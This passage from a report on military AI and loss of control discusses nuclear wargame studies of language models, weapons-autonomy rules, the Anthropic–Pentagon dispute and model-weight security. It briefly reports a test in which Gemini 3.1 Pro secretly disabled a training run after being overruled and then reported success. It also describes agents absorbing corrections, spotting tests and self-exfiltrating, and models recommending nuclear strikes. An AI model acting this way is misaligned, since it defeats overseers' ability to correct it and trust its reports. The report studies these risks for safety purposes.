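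Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked correctly, which activated the old function there too. In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It lost more than $460 million, and investors had to rescue it within days.

In this accident, as at Dhahran, an update was only partly installed and people received warnings too vague to act on. Before the market opened, Knight's computers had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error, but nobody had designed them as alerts or treated them as urgent. Knight's failure lost money because its software was connected to a stock exchange, while the Patriot's led to deaths because soldiers depended on it to stop a missile.

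### Language models in simulated crises

The Patriot and Knight's trading software followed fixed rules, whereas language models produce advice that is harder to predict. Kenneth Payne of King's College London, quoted in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), says that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but that models already advise human strategists. Researchers have therefore put models in simulated international crises to see what they choose. Even without a misaligned goal, a model told to win one of these simulations may recommend a nuclear strike because it takes the instruction too literally or misjudges the opponent.

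*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known early study. In each simulation, one model played eight countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios and ran each combination ten times. None of the models significantly de-escalated over the 14 days. In the scenario that began without a conflict, GPT-3.5's escalation score rose from 10.15 to 26.02. GPT-4-Base, which had no safety training, chose nuclear attacks most often, once giving the reason "We have it! Let's use it."

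*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) partly repeated this experiment with a small model, Mistral-7B, and ten runs per condition. Asking the model to think about de-escalation before it acted lowered its average escalation score by 57%, and reducing the randomness of its answers lowered it by 48%. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results show that some escalation is easy to prevent, but the evidence on nuclear use is thin. The prompt eliminated nuclear attacks, but there had been only about six in the ten original runs. Elbaum and Panter also did not measure whether the more cautious countries still achieved their other objectives.

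In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. No model made a concession, even when losing. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) also gives a figure of 95%, but for games in which both sides made nuclear signals, such as alerts.

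GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one, although the deadline games also had different scenarios. Payne's simulation also included accidents, which occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one. The opponent could not tell that the change was unintended. Players reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice through accidents, once after choosing a final nuclear warning and once after choosing an expanded nuclear campaign. Both choices were so close to all-out war that a single accident was enough to reach it.

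*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) gave nine models a single decision about whether to launch nuclear weapons at an opponent that could not retaliate. Each model ran 30 times in each combination of three scenarios and four languages. When the two sides were evenly matched, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of runs in English but only 17% in Japanese. Five of the nine models launched in most runs in every condition.

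*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, and the company Scale AI, is the largest study. It collected about 380,000 answers from eight models on 151 nuclear policy scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, and nearly all of these were threats.

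The studies measure nuclear use in such different ways that their rates are not directly comparable.

| Study | Rate of nuclear use | What the rate counts |
|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues, four safety-trained models | 0–0.21% | Actions |
| Rivera and colleagues, GPT-4-Base | 6.7–7.1% | Actions |
| Payne | 95% | Games with tactical nuclear use |
| Touchent | 0–100%, depending on model and condition | Runs |
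| Jensen and colleagues | Under 2% for every model | Answers on escalation |

Even the same model can behave very differently across studies. In every condition Touchent tested, GPT-5.2 launched in at least 93% of runs, but in the study by Jensen and colleagues it chose nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers. A commander could not infer from either figure what GPT-5.2 would recommend in a real crisis.

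Jensen and colleagues also found that a model can give different answers to the same question. They asked every question five times, and all five answers matched for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24%, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Two officers could therefore ask the same question and receive dangerously different advice. Consistency does not guarantee restraint, since Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often.

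### Why simulations are weak evidence about real command

Real command decisions involve staff officers, lawyers, allies and political leaders, who can question a recommendation or ask for more time. In most of these simulations, the model decides alone. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a somewhat more realistic wargame, in which human players from NATO countries faced an AI-run Russian team. The AI pressured the players effectively, but it was playing their enemy, so the game did not test how they would treat advice from a model on their own side.

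Game rules can also reward escalation. Touchent told the models that their leaders expected them to win, made a nuclear launch guarantee victory, and presented the decision as a board game because some models refused to answer a direct question. Small changes to the prompt also affected launch rates. In a scenario where Claude Sonnet was already winning, telling it to reason only in English raised its launch rate from 40% to 93%, although the prompt was already in English.

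In Rivera and colleagues' simulations, GPT-3.5 wrote the daily account of world events, whichever model was playing the countries. Some of the escalation could therefore have come from how GPT-3.5 described those events. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, lists escalation through such adjudication as one of five ways these wargames can fail. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran their own wargame between two nuclear-armed AI players and conclude that the source of the escalation is still unknown.

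Few of the studies compare models with people in the same situation, and Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that theirs has no human baseline. They cite earlier work by Lamparth and colleagues, in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a US–China wargame. In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an article for the British defence think tank RUSI, Leo Keay writes that simulations like Payne's offer "limited insights into real-world escalation dynamics". Keay also relied on simulations, though more detailed ones, and nuclear use in them usually remained limited.

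Matlin argues that wargames can expose failures but cannot establish that a model is safe enough to influence real decisions. This limit applies to reassuring results too, such as the low rate of nuclear use in Jensen and colleagues' study. The experiments also do not show that military purpose makes models more prone to error. They used general-purpose models without special military training, and none included a matched civilian crisis, such as a bank run with a deadline.

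### Connections and reaction time

The causes of these accidents are common to military and civilian systems. Rounding errors, incomplete updates, misleading alarms and inconsistent advice can occur in either. The unfamiliar conditions of war can make some of them more frequent, and secrecy can slow learning from them. But the cost of an accident depends mainly on what the system is connected to and how long people have to react. When harm builds up steadily:

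*harm = damage per minute × minutes until people stop it*

Knight lost about $10 million a minute for 45 minutes, so stopping the system after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $50 million. A missile does its damage all at once, so people can prevent the harm only before it hits. Some civilian systems leave just as little time. Between 1985 and 1987, software faults in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses. Each overdose took only seconds, and several of the patients died.

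## Whether military control is tighter in practice

Weapons can do damage in seconds, so armed forces try to control them in advance. They decide who may give an order, test equipment before units receive it, and put locks on the most dangerous weapons. People who think military use lowers the risk of losing control of AI point out that few companies do anything comparable. If they are right, military safeguards should mainly reduce the chance that people fail to stop a model, although some also lower other factors of expected harm.

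Tighter military control would have to reduce the risk a lot to offset the greater harm that weapons can do. In the earlier comparison, which used invented figures, an agent that could fire without approval was as likely to cause serious harm as a civilian research agent, but the harm was 50 times as large. To make the two risks equal, military supervision would have to cut the chance that people fail to stop the weapons agent from 1 in 5 to 1 in 250.

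### Command, locks and isolation

A chain of command makes a particular officer responsible for each decision. Officers can lose their command or face a court martial for neglecting that duty, so they have a strong personal reason to step in when a system misbehaves. This makes it more likely that someone will stop the system. The chain also restricts access, because a unit often needs a superior's permission before it can use force.

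President Trump applied a similar principle to AI in June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires US national security agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is "controllable", meaning that people can monitor what a system does and correct it when necessary. A model that always met this standard would by definition be under control.

Nuclear weapons have the strictest safeguards. Under the US two-person rule, nobody may work alone on one, and each member of the pair must be able to recognise a wrong action by the other. In a Minuteman missile launch centre, two officers have to turn their keys together, at stations too far apart for one person to reach both. Many nuclear weapons also have permissive action links, coded locks that prevent anyone from arming the weapon without authorisation from above. These measures make it less likely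 that access alone is enough to set off a weapon, since one person or one faulty order can't do it. The second person may also notice a problem in time to stop it.

Even these safeguards have lapsed. In August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a B-52, and the crew flew them to Louisiana. Several people skipped checks they should have made, and nobody noticed that the warheads were missing for about 36 hours. The protection built into the weapons still worked, and the Air Force said there had been no danger of a nuclear explosion.

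Militaries can also weaken their own locks in order to act faster. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, said that for years the Air Force had set the codes on its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force denied this.

A coded lock should work about as well on an AI agent as on a person, because whatever the agent is trying to do, it would have to obtain the code or persuade someone to enter it. The two-person rule is harder to transfer because it relies on two people rarely making the same mistake. If each would miss a problem 1 time in 10 and their mistakes are independent, both miss it only 1 time in 100. But two copies of one model have the same weights and flaws, so a second copy may add very little. Two officers who both read the model's summary of the evidence are not independent either, since a misleading summary would mislead them both.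 The rule would help more if one of them worked from the original data.

Isolated networks mainly limit a model's access to outside systems, such as the Medicare server. They also make it harder for outsiders to steal the model, which is a separate risk.

Security clearances reduce the chance that an employee will tamper with a model or remove its limits, but they do not address flaws that the model acquired in training. Investigators can check a person's debts, travel and friends. They have no such history for a model, so they must rely on tests, which the model may be able to distinguish from real use.

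### What the weapons directive covers

The main US rules on military autonomy are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued the first version in 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Trump's memorandum ordered an update to the directive by early September 2026, so some provisions of the January 2023 text may have changed since.

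The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. It requires most of them to pass two reviews by senior officials, one before formal development begins and one before units receive the weapon. The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both. The research chief joins them for the first and the acquisition chief for the second.

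The requirements affect every factor of expected harm:

- Testers must try the weapon under realistic conditions, including against an enemy that adapts, and must look for "unanticipated emergent behavior". This lowers the chance of a harmful course.
- The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator for more instructions. This limits both its access and the size of the harm.
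- Trained operators must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and engineers must be able to reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. Both make it easier to stop.

The Pentagon must also retest the software after changes, and a substantially different algorithm can require a new review by senior officials. A company usually needs no outside approval to connect an AI agent to its own production database. The claim that military control is tighter therefore has real support for weapons.

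But most military AI is not part of a weapon. The directive excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles and any system that is not a weapon system, so it does not apply to the cyber agent or the intelligence model described earlier, although either could do serious harm. Software that ranks targets for an operator to choose from can count as part of a semi-autonomous weapon, which must undergo testing but not the two senior reviews. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole kill chain, from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. That would bring much more targeting software under the rules.

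The exceptions also include supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden or mass attacks. The Patriot would probably qualify, since it shoots down incoming missiles and its crew can intervene. But in 2003 Patriot crews had about a minute to decide, and their supervision did not prevent the loss of the Tornado. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the senior reviews for urgent military need, which is likely to be most common during a war.

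Some military limits exist only as rules. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that certain weapons can already operate fully autonomously, but the military fields them as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone". In the terms used earlier, these weapons have the affordances for autonomous attack but not the permission. A commander with the right authority could grant that permission without changing the hardware.

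Outsiders also can't tell how strict the reviews are, or even whether they have rejected any proposals. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that, after the 2023 update, Pentagon officials repeatedly refused to discuss which weapons had been reviewed.

The methods for testing AI are also less developed than the rules that require testing. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* criticises the directive for lacking specific protocols for testing AI. The directive does require rigorous testing of weapons that use AI, but it leaves the methods to other guidance. Trump's memorandum ordered defence and intelligence officials to submit standard testing methods within 120 days and called for a test range for national security AI.

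### Giving orders to an agent

Military commanders assume that a subordinate who acknowledges an order will try to carry it out. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) describes six ways this assumption could fail with AI agents. Older automation could not fail in most of these ways. For example, a drone that flies between fixed points cannot misinterpret an instruction. The right-hand column of the table lists the military practice that each failure would undermine most.

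| Failure | What happens | Practice it undermines |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretive divergence | The agent understands an order differently from the officer who gave it, perhaps because an enemy has planted false information | Giving orders in ordinary language |
| Correction absorption | The agent accepts a correction but adjusts its plan so that its behaviour hardly changes | Correcting a subordinate |
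| Belief resistance | The agent trusts its own evidence over the operator's judgement | Human judgement over the use of force |
| Commitment irreversibility | Many small steps, each with approval, add up to something nobody can undo | Approval of individual actions |
| State divergence | During a long mission, the operator's picture of what the agent is doing goes out of date | Supervision from headquarters |
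| Cascade severance | One compromised agent triggers defensive reactions in others until the group stops responding to commands | Control of a whole formation |

Correction absorption is the most troubling for a chain of command because it looks like obedience. Sahoo proposes to detect it by comparing how much the agent's behaviour changed with how much the operator wanted it to change:

*correction impact ratio = actual change in behaviour ÷ intended change in behaviour*

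A ratio of 1 means the correction had its full effect, and a ratio near 0 means the agent absorbed it. Sahoo would require a ratio of at least 0.9 for large corrections and 0.6 for moderate ones before deployment.

An invented mission shows how this would work. Eight drones are watching a river crossing when an enemy feeds them false sensor data about a valuable target. The commander tells them to disregard it. One drone acknowledges the order but moves only 40% of its sensor time away from the target, giving a ratio of 0.4. The control system then restricts all eight drones to reversible actions, and the commander resets the beliefs that drone had formed from the false data. The group is back to normal 22 minutes after the attack began.

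Sahoo chose these numbers, so the scenario is not evidence that the method works. It is also an unusually easy case, because an officer can measure sensor time but would struggle to quantify how much a campaign plan should change after a correction. Sahoo wants commanders to test agents by occasionally sending them small, harmless corrections. A model that recognised the tests could comply with them and still resist an important order. Sahoo tries to prevent this by making the tests indistinguishable from routine commands, which may be difficult when the stakes are so different.

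A similar failure occurred in Lynch and colleagues' simulated AI company, where Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly disabled a training run after the project lead had overruled its objection, then reported success. That was a contrived test of a civilian research agent, but a military headquarters that relied on its agents' reports would have had the same trouble noticing a similar failure.

Some of Sahoo's remedies suit armed forces well. One is an "irreversibility budget", under which each action uses up points according to how hard it is to undo, and the agent must stop and ask for permission when the points run out. Commanders already give subordinates limits of this kind, and software outside the agent can enforce them. Military discipline could therefore help most when engineers turn it into technical limits, since an order that depends on the agent's willingness to follow it protects much less.

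### Isolation and outside scrutiny

Running a model on a network isolated from the internet can also cut its developer off from the model. AI companies discover much of their models' misbehaviour by searching logs, often long after the event, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with their agents' break-ins. On an isolated government network, a developer can search the logs only if officials share them and its staff have the necessary clearances.

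In June 2026, Bloomberg asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about a strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab during the war between the United States and Iran. Amnesty International attributes the strike to the United States and says it killed 156 people, including 120 children. Amodei said that Anthropic did not know whether Claude had been used in connection with the strike, and that such a use would not have violated the company's red lines. His answer shows that a developer may be unable to find out whether its model played a part in a disaster, let alone whether the model malfunctioned. It is not evidence that Claude contributed to the strike.

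Classified deployments are also hard for outside evaluators to study. METR could review Anthropic's risk report because the company showed it an internal version. METR's staff would need clearances to study a classified deployment, and the government could prevent them from publishing what they found.

Armed forces have their own testers, and the directive gives the Pentagon's director of operational testing a substantial role. These testers can run systems through realistic missions that an outside group would never see. But methods for detecting misalignment are unsettled even in civilian AI, as Cotra noted, and secrecy makes it harder for testers to learn from one another's mistakes.

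Isolation can still be worthwhile. If it makes a model ten times less likely to have enough access to do serious harm, but makes people five times more likely to miss the problem, the overall chance of serious harm falls by half. An army could keep more of the benefit by giving cleared staff from the developer access to the logs. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon partly follows this approach, since its models run in the cloud behind safeguards that the company operates.

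### The pressure to move quickly

Formal safeguards help only if commanders have time to use them. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy to the Pentagon's leadership that treats speed as a condition of victory. In it, he tells staff to consider moving too slowly a greater danger than "imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026).

Hegseth did not define "alignment", and he could have meant the behaviour of AI models or agreement among the department's many offices. On either reading, the rest of the memo clearly prioritises removing barriers. Officials must eliminate "blockers" in areas that include "test and evaluation and certification", and weigh risks "as if we were at war". A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. Directive 3000.09 is department policy, not a statute, but the memo does not specify whether the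 board may waive the directive's testing rules.

Officials must also report each month on how quickly their main projects deploy AI. The memo calls for measures of speed, usage and effect on missions, but not of failures or near misses. An officer who delays a project to investigate strange behaviour by an AI will therefore look worse on the measures the department collects.

Hegseth's judgement is not absurd. Whether more testing is worthwhile depends on what it prevents and what the delay costs:

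*test for another month if: fall in the chance of serious harm × size of the harm > cost of a month's delay*

Suppose, with invented figures, that another month of testing would reduce the chance of serious harm by 1 in 10,000. If that harm would cost $50 billion, the testing is worth $5 million. In peacetime the delay might cost $1 million, so the testing is worth doing. During a war the delay might cost $20 million in lost equipment and lives, and a commander would reasonably skip the testing.

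Rivalry makes delay seem more dangerous to both sides. If one army expects its opponent to deploy new models immediately, it has more reason to skip testing, and so does the opponent. If both skip it, neither gains a lead and both take on the extra risk. When weighing that risk, a commander may also overlook some of the harm, such as harm to civilians abroad or to countries outside the war.

The balance also depends on the system. Hegseth may well be right about an office assistant that drafts emails, but the memo applies the same rule to "Agent Network", a project to develop AI agents for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A mistake there could do much more harm, even though the model might be exactly the same.

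The schedule is also demanding, since Hegseth wants the newest models in military use within 30 days of their public release. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 uses, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure, or 1,000 a day for a month. Computers can run simulated trials at that rate, but nobody can hold 1,000 field exercises a day with real troops and sensors. Each new model may have different tendencies, so testers can't assume that results from the previous one still apply.

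Fast updates can also prevent accidents. The Army's corrected Patriot software reached Dhahran one day too late, and a department that could deliver updates in hours might have saved 28 lives. Newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI also show less of some forms of misbehaviour. The danger is in treating a routine correction and a new model as the same kind of update.

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that there is a wider decline in standards. In nuclear engineering, they write, experts calculated the risks and society decided how much risk to accept, even during an arms race with the Soviet Union. Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis who had worked on the atomic bomb, proposed that nuclear power should expose no one to a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000, and that designers should aim for a risk at least a thousand times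 lower. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and some AI safety organisations now use an alleged arms race with China to justify much weaker standards. They also object that terms such as "red-teaming" and "safety case" have lost the strict meanings they had in safety engineering.

Their argument partly supports the claim that military control is tighter. They regard traditional defence standards as strict and want AI to meet them, but they complain that general-purpose models are entering military use without meeting them. The paper is mainly historical and does not measure the failure rate of any military AI system, so it can't show how far standards have fallen. Hegseth's memo, which came later, fits their account well.

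Actual fighting could increase the pressure. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, consider civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts that are not between great powers. They suggest three ways in which such wars could make loss of control more likely or more harmful:

- Armies short of time and resources may deploy models before anyone has aligned them properly.
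- Governments that lose experienced staff in a long war may hand intelligence and decision-making roles to AI systems.
- Many different AI systems may interact in places where nobody can easily observe a failure, trace its cause or shut the system down.

Kempkey and colleagues call this "the most speculative of the three" hypotheses in their paper and decline to quantify it. They give good reasons for doubting it. War might make commanders more cautious about unpredictable systems, because a failure could lose a battle. Alignment might barely reduce speed or performance, in which case nobody would gain much by omitting it. Kempkey and colleagues are also not sure that war adds more pressure than ordinary competition between AI developers. The argument also depends on the warring parties being able to obtain highly capable models.

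Commanders' caution is the most important of these objections. Soldiers have reason to want weapons that do what they expect, and Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* reports that Pentagon officials complain the department has historically used too little AI. But caution about weapons may not extend to software that seems harmless. For example, a headquarters that refuses to let a model fire a missile can still adopt a planning assistant in a week.

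### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The January strategy also required officials to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services within 180 days, and the department to use models without restrictions that might limit lawful military applications. This escalated an existing conflict with Anthropic, whose Claude models were already on classified networks. Anthropic would not allow the Pentagon to use them for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

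In February 2026, Axios reported that the military had used Claude during the US intervention in Venezuela, and Anthropic said it would reassess the partnership. The Pentagon demanded access for all lawful purposes. When Anthropic refused, Hegseth moved to designate the company a "supply chain risk", a label that would have forced military contractors to cut ties with it. The Pentagon also ended a contract worth about $200 million. OpenAI rushed to reach its own agreement with the Pentagon hours before the United States went to war with Iran.

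Anthropic sued in March. Later that month Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, blocked most of the government's measures, which she described as "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation" for Anthropic's public criticism. In April, however, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate designation under a law on supply-chain security. It reasoned that a suspension would force the military to keep dealing with an unwanted supplier of important AI services during a war. Lin ruled in August that the blacklisting was illegal. The Pentagon had nevertheless stopped using Anthropic's products, including on Maven, by early October.

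Both sides had reasons related to control. Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons largely because it considered current models too unreliable to choose and attack targets without a person. In the formula for expected harm, its restriction limited the model's permissions. The Pentagon believed that the law and the chain of command should determine how the military fights. A company that can veto a use may also be able to interrupt a mission, and soldiers could die if a system they depend on stops working in combat.

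Trump's June memorandum settled this question in the Pentagon's favour by requiring agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that US forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* points out that a developer therefore can't withdraw a deployed model on its own, even if it has safety concerns.

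The rule protects against some losses of control. Without it, a hacker who broke into a supplier could use its update system to alter models across the armed forces, or a well-meant correction might fail in the middle of a battle. But the rule also removes one way to stop a misaligned model. The developer may be the first to discover a dangerous flaw, because it sees how the same model behaves for millions of civilian users, but it must convince officials before it can act. Little is lost if they respond within an hour, but the loss could be serious if they take ten days, as long as the Patriot correction took to reach Dhahran after its release.

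It is also unclear how the rule applies to OpenAI's safeguards, which the company described before Trump signed the memorandum. A filter that blocks a dangerous request might count as degrading the system, or the Pentagon may have approved it in advance.

Congress could impose stricter limits. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, a Senate panel has backed rules on military AI. The Center for American Progress calls for such rules in the 2027 defence bill in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. Limits in a statute would be harder to remove than those in a directive, because the Barrier Removal Board can't waive them.

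### Commercial developers also race

Judged only on approval before deployment, companies compare badly with armed forces. No senior official has to give written approval before a developer gives thousands of research agents access to its code. The companies also compete with one another. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some of these models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests.

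OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold models back. A developer runs its strongest models internally before any army receives them, so tight military control would not prevent a loss of control at that stage.

A week later, Anthropic did slow down. Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

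This is the opposite of Hegseth's instruction to accept imperfect alignment for the sake of speed, and it suggests that a commercial developer can sometimes be more cautious than a defence ministry. But the delay may have little effect on the race. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The delay was also voluntary, so Anthropic can reverse it at any time. A military review is harder to reverse in one respect, because a project manager can't cancel it alone, even if a more senior official can.

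It is more useful to compare particular practices. US weapons with autonomous functions probably undergo more formal review than any commercial agent. Commercial developers have better access to logs and more experience searching them for misalignment, and they publish some of their failures. An office assistant on a military network may have neither advantage, because it needs no weapons review and its developer may not see what it does. Armed forces disclose so little about their AI failures that outsiders cannot measure which side catches more of them.

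### The Trump–Xi understanding

If rivalry weakens testing, an agreement between rivals could make it easier for both to be careful. The US and Chinese presidents had already affirmed in 2024 that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Voice of America (2026) in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*

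Neither government put that agreement into a written statement after the talks. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while the Chinese account called for keeping AI "always under human control". The two descriptions are compatible, but neither specifies which decisions it covers or what a person must do.

An officer who approves every target a model proposes, without time to examine the evidence, would be "involved" under Bessent's description but would provide little more protection than having no approval rule.

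The understanding also gives neither side a way to check the other, so a general who suspects the other side of cheating has as much reason to hurry as before. Binding rules seem distant, since the United States and Russia were preparing in the same month to oppose a push at a global meeting to start negotiating legally binding limits on autonomous weapons, as Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*.

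## Theft and escape of model weights

Approval rules, monitors and isolated networks work only on the copies of a model that its owner runs. A copy could run without these safeguards if someone steals the weights or if the model copies itself to outside computers.

### What a thief gains

Someone who steals a frontier model's weights avoids the cost of training it and can run it cheaply. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. RAND estimated that running a stolen model would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. The thief would also need to know the model's architecture, meaning how its layers fit together, but could perhaps work that out from the weights.

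The developer can't see what a stolen copy is doing, so it can't block a dangerous request or notice that an agent has started to misbehave. The thief can also retrain the copy. In the 2025 conference talk *Security*, Thiergart points out that this can remove the safety training.

Nobody can recall a stolen copy. If the developer later finds a dangerous flaw, it can correct its own copies but not the thief's. If a thief makes ten copies and investigators have a 90% chance of finding each one, their chance of finding all ten is only 0.9^10, or about 35%. RAND cites two permanent leaks, of a Meta model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024, and considers at least one of them to have been among the best models then available.

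Theft leads to misuse at first, because a person decides what to do with the copy. It can lead to loss of control if that person can't direct the model. A thief is probably less able to direct it than the developer, because the thief has no record of the training and nobody to ask when the model behaves strangely. A thief who removes the safety training and then uses reinforcement learning with a flawed reward could also make the model more misaligned, as OpenAI's experiments with o3-mini suggest.

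The theft of model weights could harm countries that had nothing to do with it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a state that loses control of its AI endangers all the others. It urges governments to keep the weights of the most advanced systems away from terrorists and other rogue actors.

### Five levels of protection

RAND's 2024 report defined five security levels according to the attackers that a system could probably stop.

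| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Hobbyists, untargeted mass attacks |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Individual hackers, capable groups on low-priority jobs |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Well-known hacker groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
| 4 | Leading state hackers in most of their standard operations | Operations that a top state can run more than 100 times a year |
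| 5 | The most capable states in most of their top-priority operations | The handful of operations that such a state cares about most |

Each level adds much more demanding measures to those of the levels below it. RAND recommends two independent layers of security at level 3, four at level 4 and eight at level 5. It lists 38 ways to attack a system that holds weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff and breaking in with weapons. Strong protection against one kind of attack does not make up for weak protection against another.

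RAND concluded in 2024 that security level 5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. The experts it interviewed largely agreed about the lower levels but not about the higher ones. Some thought level 3 would be enough against every attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states. The levels are a guide based on expert opinion, and nobody has measured how often attackers break into systems at each one.

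*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes a level 5 attack as comparable to the work of 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge. These attackers could spend years and up to $1 billion on the operation. The task force behind this draft standard wants AI companies to have the option of level 5 security by 2028 or 2029.

In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were between finishing level 2 and reaching level 3, though a few might have started on level 4 and some were much lower. According to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, a report that circulated in the White House that year warned that attackers could steal models from the best existing data centres, and probably also from those under construction, such as OpenAI's Stargate.

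Models became far more capable over the next year and a half, but the reported level of security hardly changed. In December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that neither was fully at level 3.

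The rating came from two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify the report. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. But in August, Anthropic had described its own security for its more capable models as inadequate. It considered state hackers who use chains of previously unknown software flaws "out of scope" for its safeguards, and added that no frontier developer was secure enough against them. The exact level is therefore uncertain, but Anthropic does not claim it could stop a determined state.

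### Limits on outgoing data

The weights of a frontier model are so large that a slow connection can protect them. Suppose a model has 1 trillion weights and uses 2 bytes to store each one:

*1 trillion weights × 2 bytes = 2 terabytes = 16 trillion bits*

*time to move the file = size in bits ÷ bits per second*

| Speed of the outgoing connection | Time to move 2 terabytes |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes |
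| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 1.9 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days |
| 100 kilobits per second | 5.1 years |

A connection of 1 megabit per second can send a research team about 20,000 words of a model's output a second, at about 6 bytes per English word. A thief using the same connection would need six months to extract the weights, or still more than six weeks after compressing each weight from 16 bits to 4.

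Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce such a limit, so that it holds even if nobody notices the attackers. They would keep the weights in isolated "enclaves", each in a single building. Larger amounts of data would have to travel on encrypted disks, which might make it impractical to train one model across several sites.

The limit works only if the model is much larger than the output its users need. A public chatbot that produced 2 million words a second would need about 100 megabits per second, and a thief who took over the whole connection could remove the weights in about two days. Staff would probably notice because customers would stop receiving answers. A thief who used a tenth of the connection would need only 19 days and might attract much less attention.

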